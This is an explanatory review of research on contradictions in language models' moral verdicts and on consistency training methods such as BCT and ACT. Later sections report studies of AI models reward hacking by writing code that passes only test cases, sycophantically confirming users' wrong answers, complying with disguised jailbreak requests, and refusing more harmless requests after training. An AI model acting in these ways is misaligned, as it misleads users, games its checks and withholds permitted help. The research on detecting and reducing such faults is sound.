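# How consistency training resolves contradictions in the moral judgments of language models

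## What it means for a model's moral judgments to conflict, and to be made consistent

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its answers to moral questions, such as whether a white lie is acceptable or whether a promise still binds, sometimes conflict. A model may call an act permissible under one wording of a question and wrong under another, or excuse one lie and condemn a second that looks just like it.

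Consistency training is a family of methods for removing such conflicts. It rewards a model for answering related prompts alike, or for giving answers that fit together, without outside labels for the right answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep its own reply to a plain prompt when the prompt also carried an irrelevant cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. Without labels, the training signal doesn't indicate which of two conflicting moral answers is right. To resolve the conflict, the model still has to change one of the answers or distinguish the two cases.

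### Reading a verdict as a probability

A bare yes or no is too coarse a record of a model's moral judgment, because the model computes something finer. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After the question whether some act is permissible, part of that probability falls on "yes", part on "no", and part on everything else. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn these quantities into a strength of belief. They add up the probability of every way of assenting ("yes", "sure", "indeed" and so on), do the same for every way of dissenting, and take a ratio:

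verdict = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

The ratio leaves out evasions, such as a reply that an AI model cannot address the matter. A verdict of 0.8 that an act is permissible means that "yes" receives 80% of the probability the model gives to straight answers. The measure covers only what a model reveals when asked, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

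The prompt has to make a moral word a likely continuation. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares the probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", with that of 14 disapproving ones after an unfinished sentence about an act. When the sentence lacked the word "morally", the small model Llama-3.2-1B put only 2 to 16% of its next-token probability on evaluative words of any kind. Two priming sentences raised the share to 31 to 63%.

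Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so researchers often estimate a verdict by asking repeatedly and counting the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this with 28 models on 680 ambiguous and 687 clear-cut scenarios. They posed each scenario in six forms (three templates, each with the two possible actions in either order), matched every reply to one of the two actions, and averaged over the forms. The analyst must choose how much weight to give each form, since nobody knows how a typical user would phrase the question, and different weights can yield different verdicts.

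Averaging over wordings can also hide a conflict. An overall verdict of 0.5 may come from a model that is uncertain under every wording, or from one that confidently answers "yes" under half the wordings and "no" under the rest. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the average uncertainty within a wording and the agreement between wordings, of which only poor agreement indicates a conflict. They found high confidence with poor agreement hard to interpret, because such a model seems to hold a definite belief that changes with the phrasing.

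The probability of the verdict word can be misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a model acting as a judge with four permitted verdicts, and in 279 responses that probability never fell below 0.99998, because the written reasoning had already settled the verdict and the last word only repeated it. Sampling whole answers, including the reasoning, avoids this problem but takes more compute. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, drew 60 answers per scenario from each of 22 models, mostly with reasoning switched off, and saw only marginal differences when they switched it on. On dilemmas from the ambiguous set of 2023, 19 of the 22 models leaned against breaking the moral rule at stake, and newer models from most developers leaned more strongly than older ones. The models of 2023 had mostly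 given probabilities near 0.5.

A model's starting dispositions are the probabilities it assigns to moral answers before consistency training. In a recent model, many of these are far from neutral.

### Why a model need not hold a single moral view

A person who gives two different answers to the same moral question has usually made a mistake. That inference is weaker for a language model because of how developers build it. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text written by many authors who disagree about right and wrong. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to a writer who can voice many characters. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant whom users meet. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) had earlier traced the behaviour of chat systems to the characters in novels, interviews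 and other training text. On this account, rewording a question may elicit a somewhat different character with different moral opinions, rather than only adding noise to the answer.

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories, then removed the character description at each of 3,846 decision points and compared the choices. About three quarters of the time, the model's default choice was one the character would accept. When it was not, the model was more cautious than the character. Models therefore seem to bring their own dispositions to whatever role a prompt gives them.

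Stronger evidence for unity comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts requested a probability, others a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single inferred number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time; for weaker models it did much worse. This is evidence against the idea that models merely echo the latest prompt. But all three domains are factual, and a model with one settled estimate of whether a patient is ill may still have conflicting views about promises. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred beliefs shifted as a model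 deliberated, and they leave open whether a belief belongs to the model, to a character or to a single conversation.

### Three kinds of conflict

A hypothetical example, with numbers that don't come from any experiment, helps distinguish the kinds of conflict. In the first case, someone breaks a promise to a friend to help a stranger, and the model judges the act as described in three different wordings. In the other three cases, someone lies out of kindness.

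| Case | Wording or variant | Probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | neutral | 0.55 |
| Broken promise | told by the promise-breaker | 0.60 |
| Broken promise | told by the friend | 0.10 |
| Kind lie A | praising a bad dinner | 0.80 |
| Kind lie B | praising a friend's weak manuscript | 0.30 |
| Kind lie C | praising an employee's weak report | 0.25 |

**Between rewordings of one case.** The promise-breaker and the friend describe the same act, so 0.60 and 0.10 cannot both be the right verdict on it. The verdicts for the neutral wording and the promise-breaker's are much closer and fall on the same side of 0.5, so they conflict if one measures distances but not if one counts reversals. Real models are more consistent under some rewordings than others. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five families of models kept the same yes-or-no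 verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, while *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models diverged when only the narrator's point of view changed.

A retelling can also add new facts. If the friend adds that he waited all night at a hospital, the case has changed and a different verdict may be right. Sauter and Schirmer designed their study to separate changes in wording from changes in fact. They average over forms of the question, and separately they alter the situation, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the agent's family. These alterations mostly raised the probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the judgments of the 132 people in their survey shifted too. Whether such a shift is a fault depends on whether family ties matter morally, and measuring consistency can't settle that question.

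**Between related cases.** Excusing the lie about the dinner and condemning the lie about the manuscript is not in itself a contradiction, since these are two acts. The contradiction needs a further premise, the link, which is the claim that the two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way and so call for the same judgment. The philosopher Norbert Paulo, building on work by Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar, calls this clash a practical inconsistency. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019), he defines two responses to similar cases as practically inconsistent when they would lead to mutually exclusive actions if the cases were one and the same.

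A model's judgment about a single case can also conflict with a principle it endorses. If the model endorses the principle that lying is always wrong, that principle contradicts its 0.80 for the lie about the dinner. The principle that lying is usually wrong allows for the exception. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on how strictly the model interprets the principle and how strongly it endorses it.

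### Three ways out

Paulo retells Campbell's example of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter in the Second World War who collapsed at the door of a family in the mountains while fleeing the Nazis. The mother admired him but concluded that they must hand him over, because they would all be killed if he were discovered. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her. She could find no relevant difference between the two young men, and she changed her mind about Jan.

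She could instead have kept her verdict on Jan and accepted, with horror, that a family in Oslo should give up Marius as well. Or she could have rejected the link and pointed to a difference between the cases. A conflict between two cases can end with a change in the first verdict, a change in the second, or a distinction between the cases. Since a model's verdicts are probabilities, both verdicts can also shift partway.

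In the case of the kind lies, the verdict on the manuscript can rise towards the verdict on the dinner, the verdict on the dinner can fall, or both can stand because a writer needs an honest opinion and a host does not. Anyone who draws such a distinction has to defend it. Paulo illustrates this with Peter Singer's argument that a person who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give money to save a starving child far away. A critic may object that many others could help the starving child. Singer replies that the duty to wade in remains even if idle bystanders surround the pond. Two wordings of the same case can't be distinguished in this way unless the change in wording has changed the facts.

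### Consistency, coherence and reflective equilibrium

Verdicts are consistent when they do not contradict one another. They are coherent to the degree that they support or predict one another, which is a stronger requirement. A model that accepted no link between the three kind lies would be consistent however it judged each one. Its verdicts would also cohere if it held that kind praise becomes wrong once the listener relies on it to improve a piece of work, because that belief would explain why it gave the dinner a high number and the manuscript and the report low ones. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a formal probabilistic standard to models, finds little exact coherence, and treats the departures as something to measure.

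John Rawls proposed that people resolve such conflicts by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases to one another until the two agree. He called the resulting state reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person may drop a principle because it condemns an act she is sure is right, or keep the principle and change her view of the act. Rawls would discard hesitant judgments at the outset. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up later but is no reason to exclude it from the start. Philosophers also disagree about whether initial judgments deserve any priority over those formed during the process. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends the method to developers who want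 models to respect human values. He addresses a standard objection, that the method can lead to several equally coherent sets of moral beliefs, by replying that one can still compare them, as scientists compare theories, by scope and explanatory power.

### Whether models ought to be coherent at all

All this assumes that a contradiction is a defect. Hofweber and colleagues, who count consistency as part of "coherence", deny that this is so in every language model. They argue that whether a system's internal states are defective depends on what those states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, but a base model's states are defective only if they predict the training text badly. Since that text is full of contradictions, a base model that reproduces them is working as it should. On their view, it is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory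 beliefs.

They argue that a norm of consistency applies once developers train a model to be truthful, because such a model aims at truth and contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. For degrees of belief, they rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a set of beliefs is scored by its squared distance from the truth, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. For any set that breaks the laws of probability, there is then another that obeys them and scores better however the world turns out.

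The weak part of this argument is the claim that a model's judgments aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues themselves note that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Moral verdicts raise a further difficulty, because philosophers dispute whether moral claims can be true in the required sense. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) follows Donald Davidson in treating some coherence as a precondition for attributing beliefs at all. On that view, a model whose verdicts change with every rewording has no moral belief on the matter, so it has broken no norm of belief. Paulo's discussion offers a more modest reason for consistency that needs no theory of belief. People whose moral responses vary without reason are unpredictable, and others stop trusting them. The same seems to apply to a model that people consult for advice, whatever its internal states turn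 out to be.

Even where the norm holds, it is incomplete. Hofweber and colleagues observe that a demand for coherence may come with no method for meeting it, and that fine-tuning changes a model from outside rather than through the model's own response to reasons. The mother in the mountains weighed Jan against Marius and found one judgment firmer than the other; a training procedure may or may not do anything comparable. This leaves open what decides which verdict changes, and whether the starting dispositions fix the result, so that someone who knew them all could predict where training would end.

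## How often models contradict themselves on moral questions, and why

Language models contradict themselves on moral questions at measured rates ranging from zero to 78%. Most of the variation comes from what the researchers changed in the prompt, how contested their cases were, and what they counted as a change of verdict.

The largest set of rewordings comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information to decide. A fifth model rewrote the posts in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten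 posts.

Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather or removing one sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Short cues about who was to blame, such as "most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%. Shifts in point of view changed 24.3%. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect (27.3%), but a first-person version without the forum's jargon still changed 21.3%. Some of the effect of these shifts may come from differences in the instructions given to the models, which the paper describes as tailored to each format in one place and as identical in another.

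Verdicts were least stable on posts where the models' answers already varied. The researchers sampled 15 answers to each of 200 unaltered posts, and posts with a wide spread of answers were about twice as likely to get a new verdict after an edit as posts with a narrow one. The verdict "no one is at fault" was also far less stable than "the other party is at fault". The paper gives two different flip rates for the former, 30.2% and 54.0%, but both are well above the latter's 8.9%.

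### Changing the question and leaving the story alone

The same researchers also kept the posts fixed and varied the instructions. In one format, the model had to explain itself before giving a verdict. In another, the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation. Verdicts matched across structured formats like these only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers removed the list of verdicts and gave the model only the post, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A classifier converted these free-form replies into the five verdicts, but human annotators agreed on the category for only 66.1% of a sample, so some of the difference is labelling error.

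The paper concludes that the format of the question matters more than any change to the story. The comparison is uneven, however, because the format test used a harder sample, which will produce more flips whatever the researchers change. They drew equal numbers of the four blame verdicts, as GPT-4.1 had assigned them. The less stable "everyone" and "no one" verdicts therefore made up half the sample, and the stable "other party" verdict made up a quarter, compared with 55.6% of the full set.

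*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) examines how spreading a question over a conversation affects a model's advice. The study simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each began with one of 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. A scripted user gave one reason for the act and one against it, then asked what to do. A judge model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

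Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation for or against the act in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving both reasons in one message rather than over two turns flipped it in 10 to 24%. The models tended to favor the reason that came last, but the average effect of order was significant only when the reasons came in separate turns. Small talk about the weather had no effect. Three of the four models shifted their advice towards a user's stated opinion, by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average.

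Older models failed simpler tests. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models the two-option scenarios that Scherrer and colleagues wrote, and swapped the options, their letters, or both. Some models favoured the first or last option, and others favoured a particular letter. Llama-2-13b tended to pick B in the ambiguous scenarios, whatever B stood for. After a correction for both biases, average consistency was 84.8% in the clear-cut scenarios and 60.7% in the ambiguous ones.

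### Two small studies with opposite results

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* reports near-perfect paraphrase scores for five models released by April 2026. These scores look much better than the Reddit results, but the test had only ten pairs, and the 95% intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. A model that changed its verdict on a fifth of all paraphrases would still be consistent on all ten pairs about one time in nine. Turning on written reasoning, with the wording unchanged, altered between 1% and 9% of verdicts across the study's 100 scenarios.

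Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. When the Reddit study ran its format test on four reasoning models, 19.4% of verdicts still changed. In the models whose reasoning was readable, the verdict stayed the same across formats in only 37.9% of scenarios that prompted re-checking under every format, against 76.2% of scenarios with no re-checking. The study attributes this difference to ambiguity in the scenarios, which both prompts a model to reconsider and makes its verdict unstable.

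The 78% figure comes from *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), which tested whether a model stays consistent within one ethical school. The researchers wrote four scenarios and posed each in three ways for each of three schools: deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (by their consequences) and virtue ethics (by the character of the person acting). They tested three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Language models and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers compared them in pairs.

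The headline figure is seven conflicts among nine pairs of answers, and it comes from one scenario under the deontological prompts, a lie to a mother with dementia about her dead husband. Counting the cells of the paper's tables gives 9 conflicts in 36 pairs (25%) for deontology, 7 (19%) for utilitarianism and 3 (8%) for virtue ethics. The paper's averages for the last two are somewhat higher, at 22% and about 14%.

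Some of these conflicts are doubtful. In the worked example, Llama receives two deontological prompts, one on whether it is morally correct to lie to the mother and the other on whether it is correct to tell her the truth. Both answers describe the question as complex. They count as conflicting because in one the matter depends on motives and consequences, while in the other the speaker must weigh honesty against harm, but a person could hold both views without contradiction.

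### Why the rates differ

| Study | What changed | Repeats of one prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* | trivial details; point of view | 3 | 7.5%; 24.3% |
| Tennant and colleagues | order of reasons; number of turns | none | 13–22%; 10–24% |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | paraphrase | 3 | 0 or 1 pair in 10 |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | emphasis within one ethical school | none | 8–25% of pairs |

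A model choosing among five verdicts can change its answer in more ways than one answering yes or no. In the Reddit study, 42% of the flips after edits to the story didn't change whether the narrator was blamed or excused. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and verdicts are least stable in those cases. The models also differ in age and size, so the table can't be used as a ranking.

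Chance also produces flips. Suppose a model calls an act permissible 80% of the time under each of two wordings. If a researcher samples one answer per wording, the two answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the wording has no effect. In general, if the model calls the act permissible with probability p, the flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is 0.5. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives different answers to an identical prompt.

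The Reddit study measured random variation in verdicts by posing every unaltered post three times. The share of posts with inconsistent verdicts ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. The paper concludes that the effect of trivial edits, which changed 7.5% of verdicts, falls largely within this noise. That seems to understate GPT-4.1's sensitivity to the edits. A post counts as noisy if any of its three runs differs from the others, whereas a flip requires one new run to differ from the majority of the three, which happens less often. For a model wavering between two verdicts, chance alone should produce flips at one third to two thirds of the noise rate. That is at most 2.6% for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed 7.3% of the time after trivial edits. For DeepSeek, the maximum is 8.9% and the observed rate is 8.2%, so chance could explain all of its flips. The effect of point of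 view is well above the noise in all four models.

Tennant and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. They also used a single random seed because of the cost of trying others. These settings remove most of the noise, though commercial systems are not perfectly repeatable even then. A temperature of zero also exaggerates small differences, because a model that always gives its most probable answer will reverse its advice when the probability of one option falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Some of the 13 to 22% may be reversals of this sort, in which the model was close to undecided and the order of the reasons barely mattered.

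Sampling many answers under each wording would show how much the probability of an answer changes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) drew 300 answers per version from models acting as agents in a scenario involving a stock trade. It measured the effect of morally irrelevant changes with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In four models, renaming the stock, the tools or the manager had weak to moderate effects (0.11 to 0.16), while changing the wording and sentence structure had effects above 0.53. Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never committed the violation in 27,000 trials, but the paper notes that models that always refuse in this scenario may not do so in unfamiliar dilemmas.

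An average can also stay the same while individual verdicts flip, if the flips cancel out. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had one model paraphrase 285 questions and discarded any paraphrase that either of two other models judged not equivalent. Four models then showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put a living subject first. This rules out a large shift in one direction, but it doesn't show that each question kept its verdict.

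### Three consistent authors and a contradictory majority

Chance and indecision explain why a model's verdict varies from one prompt to the next, but not why it would confidently hold several moral claims that can't all be true. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) trace such contradictions to the texts a model learns from.

Their explanation starts from the discursive dilemma, a known problem in voting theory in which people who are each consistent reach inconsistent majority verdicts. Let p be the claim that praising a friend's bad dinner is permissible, and q the claim that praising his weak manuscript is permissible. Three authors judge p, q, and whether both claims hold.

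| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Author 2 thinks a writer needs honesty but a host does not. Author 3 thinks a host can take criticism but a struggling writer can't. Each author is consistent, but voting on each sentence separately leads the majority to accept p, accept q, and deny that both are true.

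Betz and Richardson claim that pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, amounts to such a vote. A model trained to match its texts gives a sentence a probability roughly equal to how often those texts present it as true. Pretraining doesn't check sentences against one another. Their moral example is Delphi, an earlier system built to give ethical verdicts, which judged it wrong to hurt a cat so that a dog could survive, wrong to hurt the dog so that the cat could survive, and wrong to let both die. If three writers each accepted a different one of these options, a majority would reject every option, as Delphi did. But a single writer who believed that every option is wrong in some situations could give the same verdicts, so the example illustrates the claim without confirming it.

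To test the idea, they invented a language that can only express rankings, such as tennis players ranked by height. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking, and trained a fresh model on each society's texts. Where most authors had a view they could express, the model's probability for a sentence came close to the share of authors who agreed with it. Some models broke as many as one in five of the constraints that a consistent ranking must satisfy (if A is taller than B and B than C, then A is taller than C). Models tended to break more constraints when their society's votes did, with a correlation of 0.54. This solidly supports aggregation as one cause, but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Further training on a model's own texts reduced the violations.

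A model that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can copy the votes in the table without contradicting itself. It would assign 2/3 to p, 2/3 to q and 1/3 to both together, which obeys the laws of probability, as any average of consistent and complete opinions must. The contradiction appears only when someone rounds each number to a yes or a no. Betz and Richardson's test, taken from fuzzy logic, is stricter than probability theory. For three claims that can't all be true, it requires that the two lowest probabilities add up to no more than 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 fail this test, although they satisfy probability theory, which requires only that the three add up to no more than 2.

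The votes themselves can violate the laws of probability when authors leave implications unstated. For example, an author may write that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, but not that A is taller than C. Betz and Richardson count the missing statement as half a vote, although it follows from the other two. They found more incoherence in models trained on authors who left out such implications, and people who write about morality rarely spell out everything their views imply.

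Betz and Richardson concede that they haven't shown the same result in models trained on natural language. Their models also had no later training as assistants, unlike the chat models in the other studies. And a discursive dilemma needs at least three connected claims, so it doesn't directly explain why a model changes its answer when a single question is reworded. A related effect might explain this. If people who tell their own story tend to hold different opinions from people who write case reports, a model that matches its training texts would answer differently in each style. The experiment didn't test this.

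### When a rewording changes the case

One of the Reddit posts came from a man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. She asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he tried to gently dissuade her. Three of the four models answered that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to answering that he was at fault.

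A model can blame the man in one version and excuse him in the other without contradicting itself, even though what happened over the tea is the same in both. The new sentence is also evidence about him. A man who asks whether he overstepped seems open to correction, while one who declares himself innocent may have been more overbearing than his account admits. The models seem to have drawn this kind of inference in general, since self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across the data. The inference may be unfair to him, but the model is still judging a somewhat different situation.

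The same doubt applies to the large effect of point of view. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict, but the paper notes that a retelling can subtly change who seems to have acted, what they seem to have intended and how close the parties seem to be, any of which can matter morally. In the simulated conversations, too, a user who raises an objection after the model's first reply may be signalling that the objection matters a lot to them. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that order can suggest this, though their main analysis treats it as irrelevant. The study of thinking modes counts a set of three cases as inconsistent if any one gets a different verdict, but the traits that vary across its sets include criminal history as well as race and gender.

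This defence is harder to make for other changes. Swapping the letters on two options adds no information about the case, and neither does moving the same instructions to the system prompt. If such a change shifts the probability of a verdict by more than chance would explain, the model has judged the same case in two ways. A verdict that flips when the options are reversed is therefore a fairly clean sign of inconsistency. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained models on moral arguments, uses these flips to measure inconsistency and separately tests whether the models side with the narrator.

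For the doubtful rewordings, a researcher could ask the model what the man intended in each version, how much pressure he applied, and whether his girlfriend felt free to refuse. These questions should go in separate conversations, because explanations given alongside a verdict tend to change with it. If the answers match and the verdicts still differ, the model is probably contradicting itself. If the answers differ, the model has read the two versions as different cases, and the researcher then has to judge whether the text supports that reading.

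## Training toward a reference answer, a majority or an average

When a model judges two wordings of the same case differently, the training target determines which verdict changes. Some methods keep the answer to one wording fixed and train the model to match it on the rest. Other methods use a majority vote or an average over all the wordings. In the hypothetical case of the broken promise, the model gave "permissible" a probability of 0.55 in a neutral wording, 0.60 in the promise-breaker's telling and 0.10 in the friend's. Training could lead the model to either verdict, depending on the target.

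### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question. The wrapped prompt asks it again with a cue that ought to make no difference, such as the user's remark that they like answer A. Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, first have the initial model answer the clean prompt and store its reply. They then fine-tune the model to give that reply to the wrapped prompt, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

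L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the stored reply and p is the probability the model currently gives it. The stored reply stays fixed, so training moves the answer to the wrapped prompt. The loss has no term that keeps the answer to the clean prompt in place, though, and that answer may drift as the weights change.

When a model is nearly undecided, chance affects which reply the researchers store. Suppose the clean prompt is the neutral telling of the broken promise and the wrapped prompt is the friend's telling. The model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.55 on the neutral telling and 0.10 on the friend's, so it will answer "impermissible" in 45% of samples from the neutral telling. If the stored reply is "permissible", the loss on the friend's telling starts at −ln 0.10, or 2.3, and training raises the probability of "permissible" there.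 If the stored reply is "impermissible", the loss starts at only 0.1 and training lowers that probability further, away from 0.55. Over many samples, training moves the probability p toward 0.55, where the expected loss, −0.55 ln p − 0.45 ln(1 − p), is lowest. With only one sample, chance decides whether p rises or falls. Always storing the most probable reply would remove the chance, but it would set a target probability of 1 even when the model's preference is weak.

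Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues devised, works on the model's internal computations instead of its words. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. ACT records the initial model's activations on the clean prompt and trains the model to reproduce them on the wrapped one. The loss is a squared distance, averaged over token positions t and layers l:

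L = mean over t, l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l) − h₀(clean, t, l)‖²

Here h is the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ is the recorded activations, which stay fixed. Because ACT doesn't sample a reply, it should carry over the model's uncertainty about the clean prompt as well as its leaning.

Before training anything, the researchers copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it read the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training on every token position made models behave erratically, so ACT compares only the text that both prompts end with. That suits prompts that put an opinion before a question, but two tellings of a broken promise may share only the closing question, which would give ACT very little to match.

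### What the DeepMind experiments found

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, first to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the wrapped prompts, the user favoured an incorrect answer. The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Its accuracy on the plain questions also rose slightly. Gemini already avoided the wrong answer 86.0% of the time before training, so it had less room to improve. BCT raised this to 89.2%, while the change under ACT, to 86.7%, was within the margin of error.

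Their second target was jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. On one set of these prompts, Gemini's compliance rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% after BCT but only to 52.2% after ACT. BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. In one test, the share of these it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after BCT and to 95.2% after ACT.

BCT and ACT seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the activations on the two prompts less similar even as the answers converged, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. A model trained with BCT and one trained with ACT could therefore be equally consistent across a set of wordings and still behave differently on a new one.

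These gains depend on the clean answer being the better one. Irpan and colleagues point out that their methods could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak data, they kept only requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised, so each training example moved a bad answer towards a good one. They could build this filter because they already knew that refusal was right. A similar filter for moral dilemmas would need a moral verdict from outside the model, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

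### When the reference answer carries the fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens to models that start with a fault. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: four versions of Llama 3.1, plus Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They fine-tuned each to misbehave in one of four ways:

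- **Reward hacking:** gaming the measure of success, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** harmful behaviour in general, which appears after training on narrow bad advice, here about money.
- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

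They then applied consistency training and compared how often each fault appeared before and after. They excluded runs in which the first step had not produced the fault.

In a sycophancy example for BCT and ACT, the user's clean prompt is a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. In the wrapped version, the user proposes 14, gives mistaken reasoning for it and asks whether it is right. In a financial example, the user asks whether to do anything with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped version adds that they will take significant risks for higher returns. This addition may be relevant, since a sensible adviser would want to know how much risk a client accepts. Unlike DeepMind's, this BCT loss trains the model to match the full set of probabilities it produces on the clean prompt, so the friend's verdict on the broken promise would move towards 0.55 whatever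 reply the model sampled.

The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, followed by the mean change in its frequency in percentage points. Each cell covers 20 runs on the smaller models.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100%; −55.2 | 95%; −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95%; −17.2 | 95%; −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 30%; +9.5 | 70%; −13.2 |
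| Sycophancy | 10%; +18.8 | 35%; +10.0 |

The two methods that reduced sycophancy at DeepMind increased it in Africa and Mani's experiments, although the BCT increase could be due to chance. They attribute the difference to the starting models. DeepMind's usually gave sound replies to clean prompts, while theirs were already sycophantic, so even their replies to clean prompts often showed the fault. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own example, because a bare request for a common divisor offers no opinion to agree with. The explanation fits emergent misalignment better, because they had induced that fault with the wrapped financial prompts, which may have left the answers to clean prompts less affected.

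The study also covers five methods in which the model writes its own training examples. Self-Confidence samples three replies and keeps the one the model finds most probable. Diverse-Decoding generates three replies by different procedures and lets a separate ranking model choose. Multi-View Consistency keeps a reply only if the model gives the same answer in at least one other format. Self-Refinement has the model revise a draft, and Self-Rewarding has it grade its reply and adds the grade to the training text. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Spurious correlation fell in half of them, as chance would predict, and sycophancy in only 25%. (Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their counts for the four faults add up to 682.)

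### What made the training help or harm

Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions already trained to act as assistants. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to correct stable faults such as sycophancy before they train for consistency.

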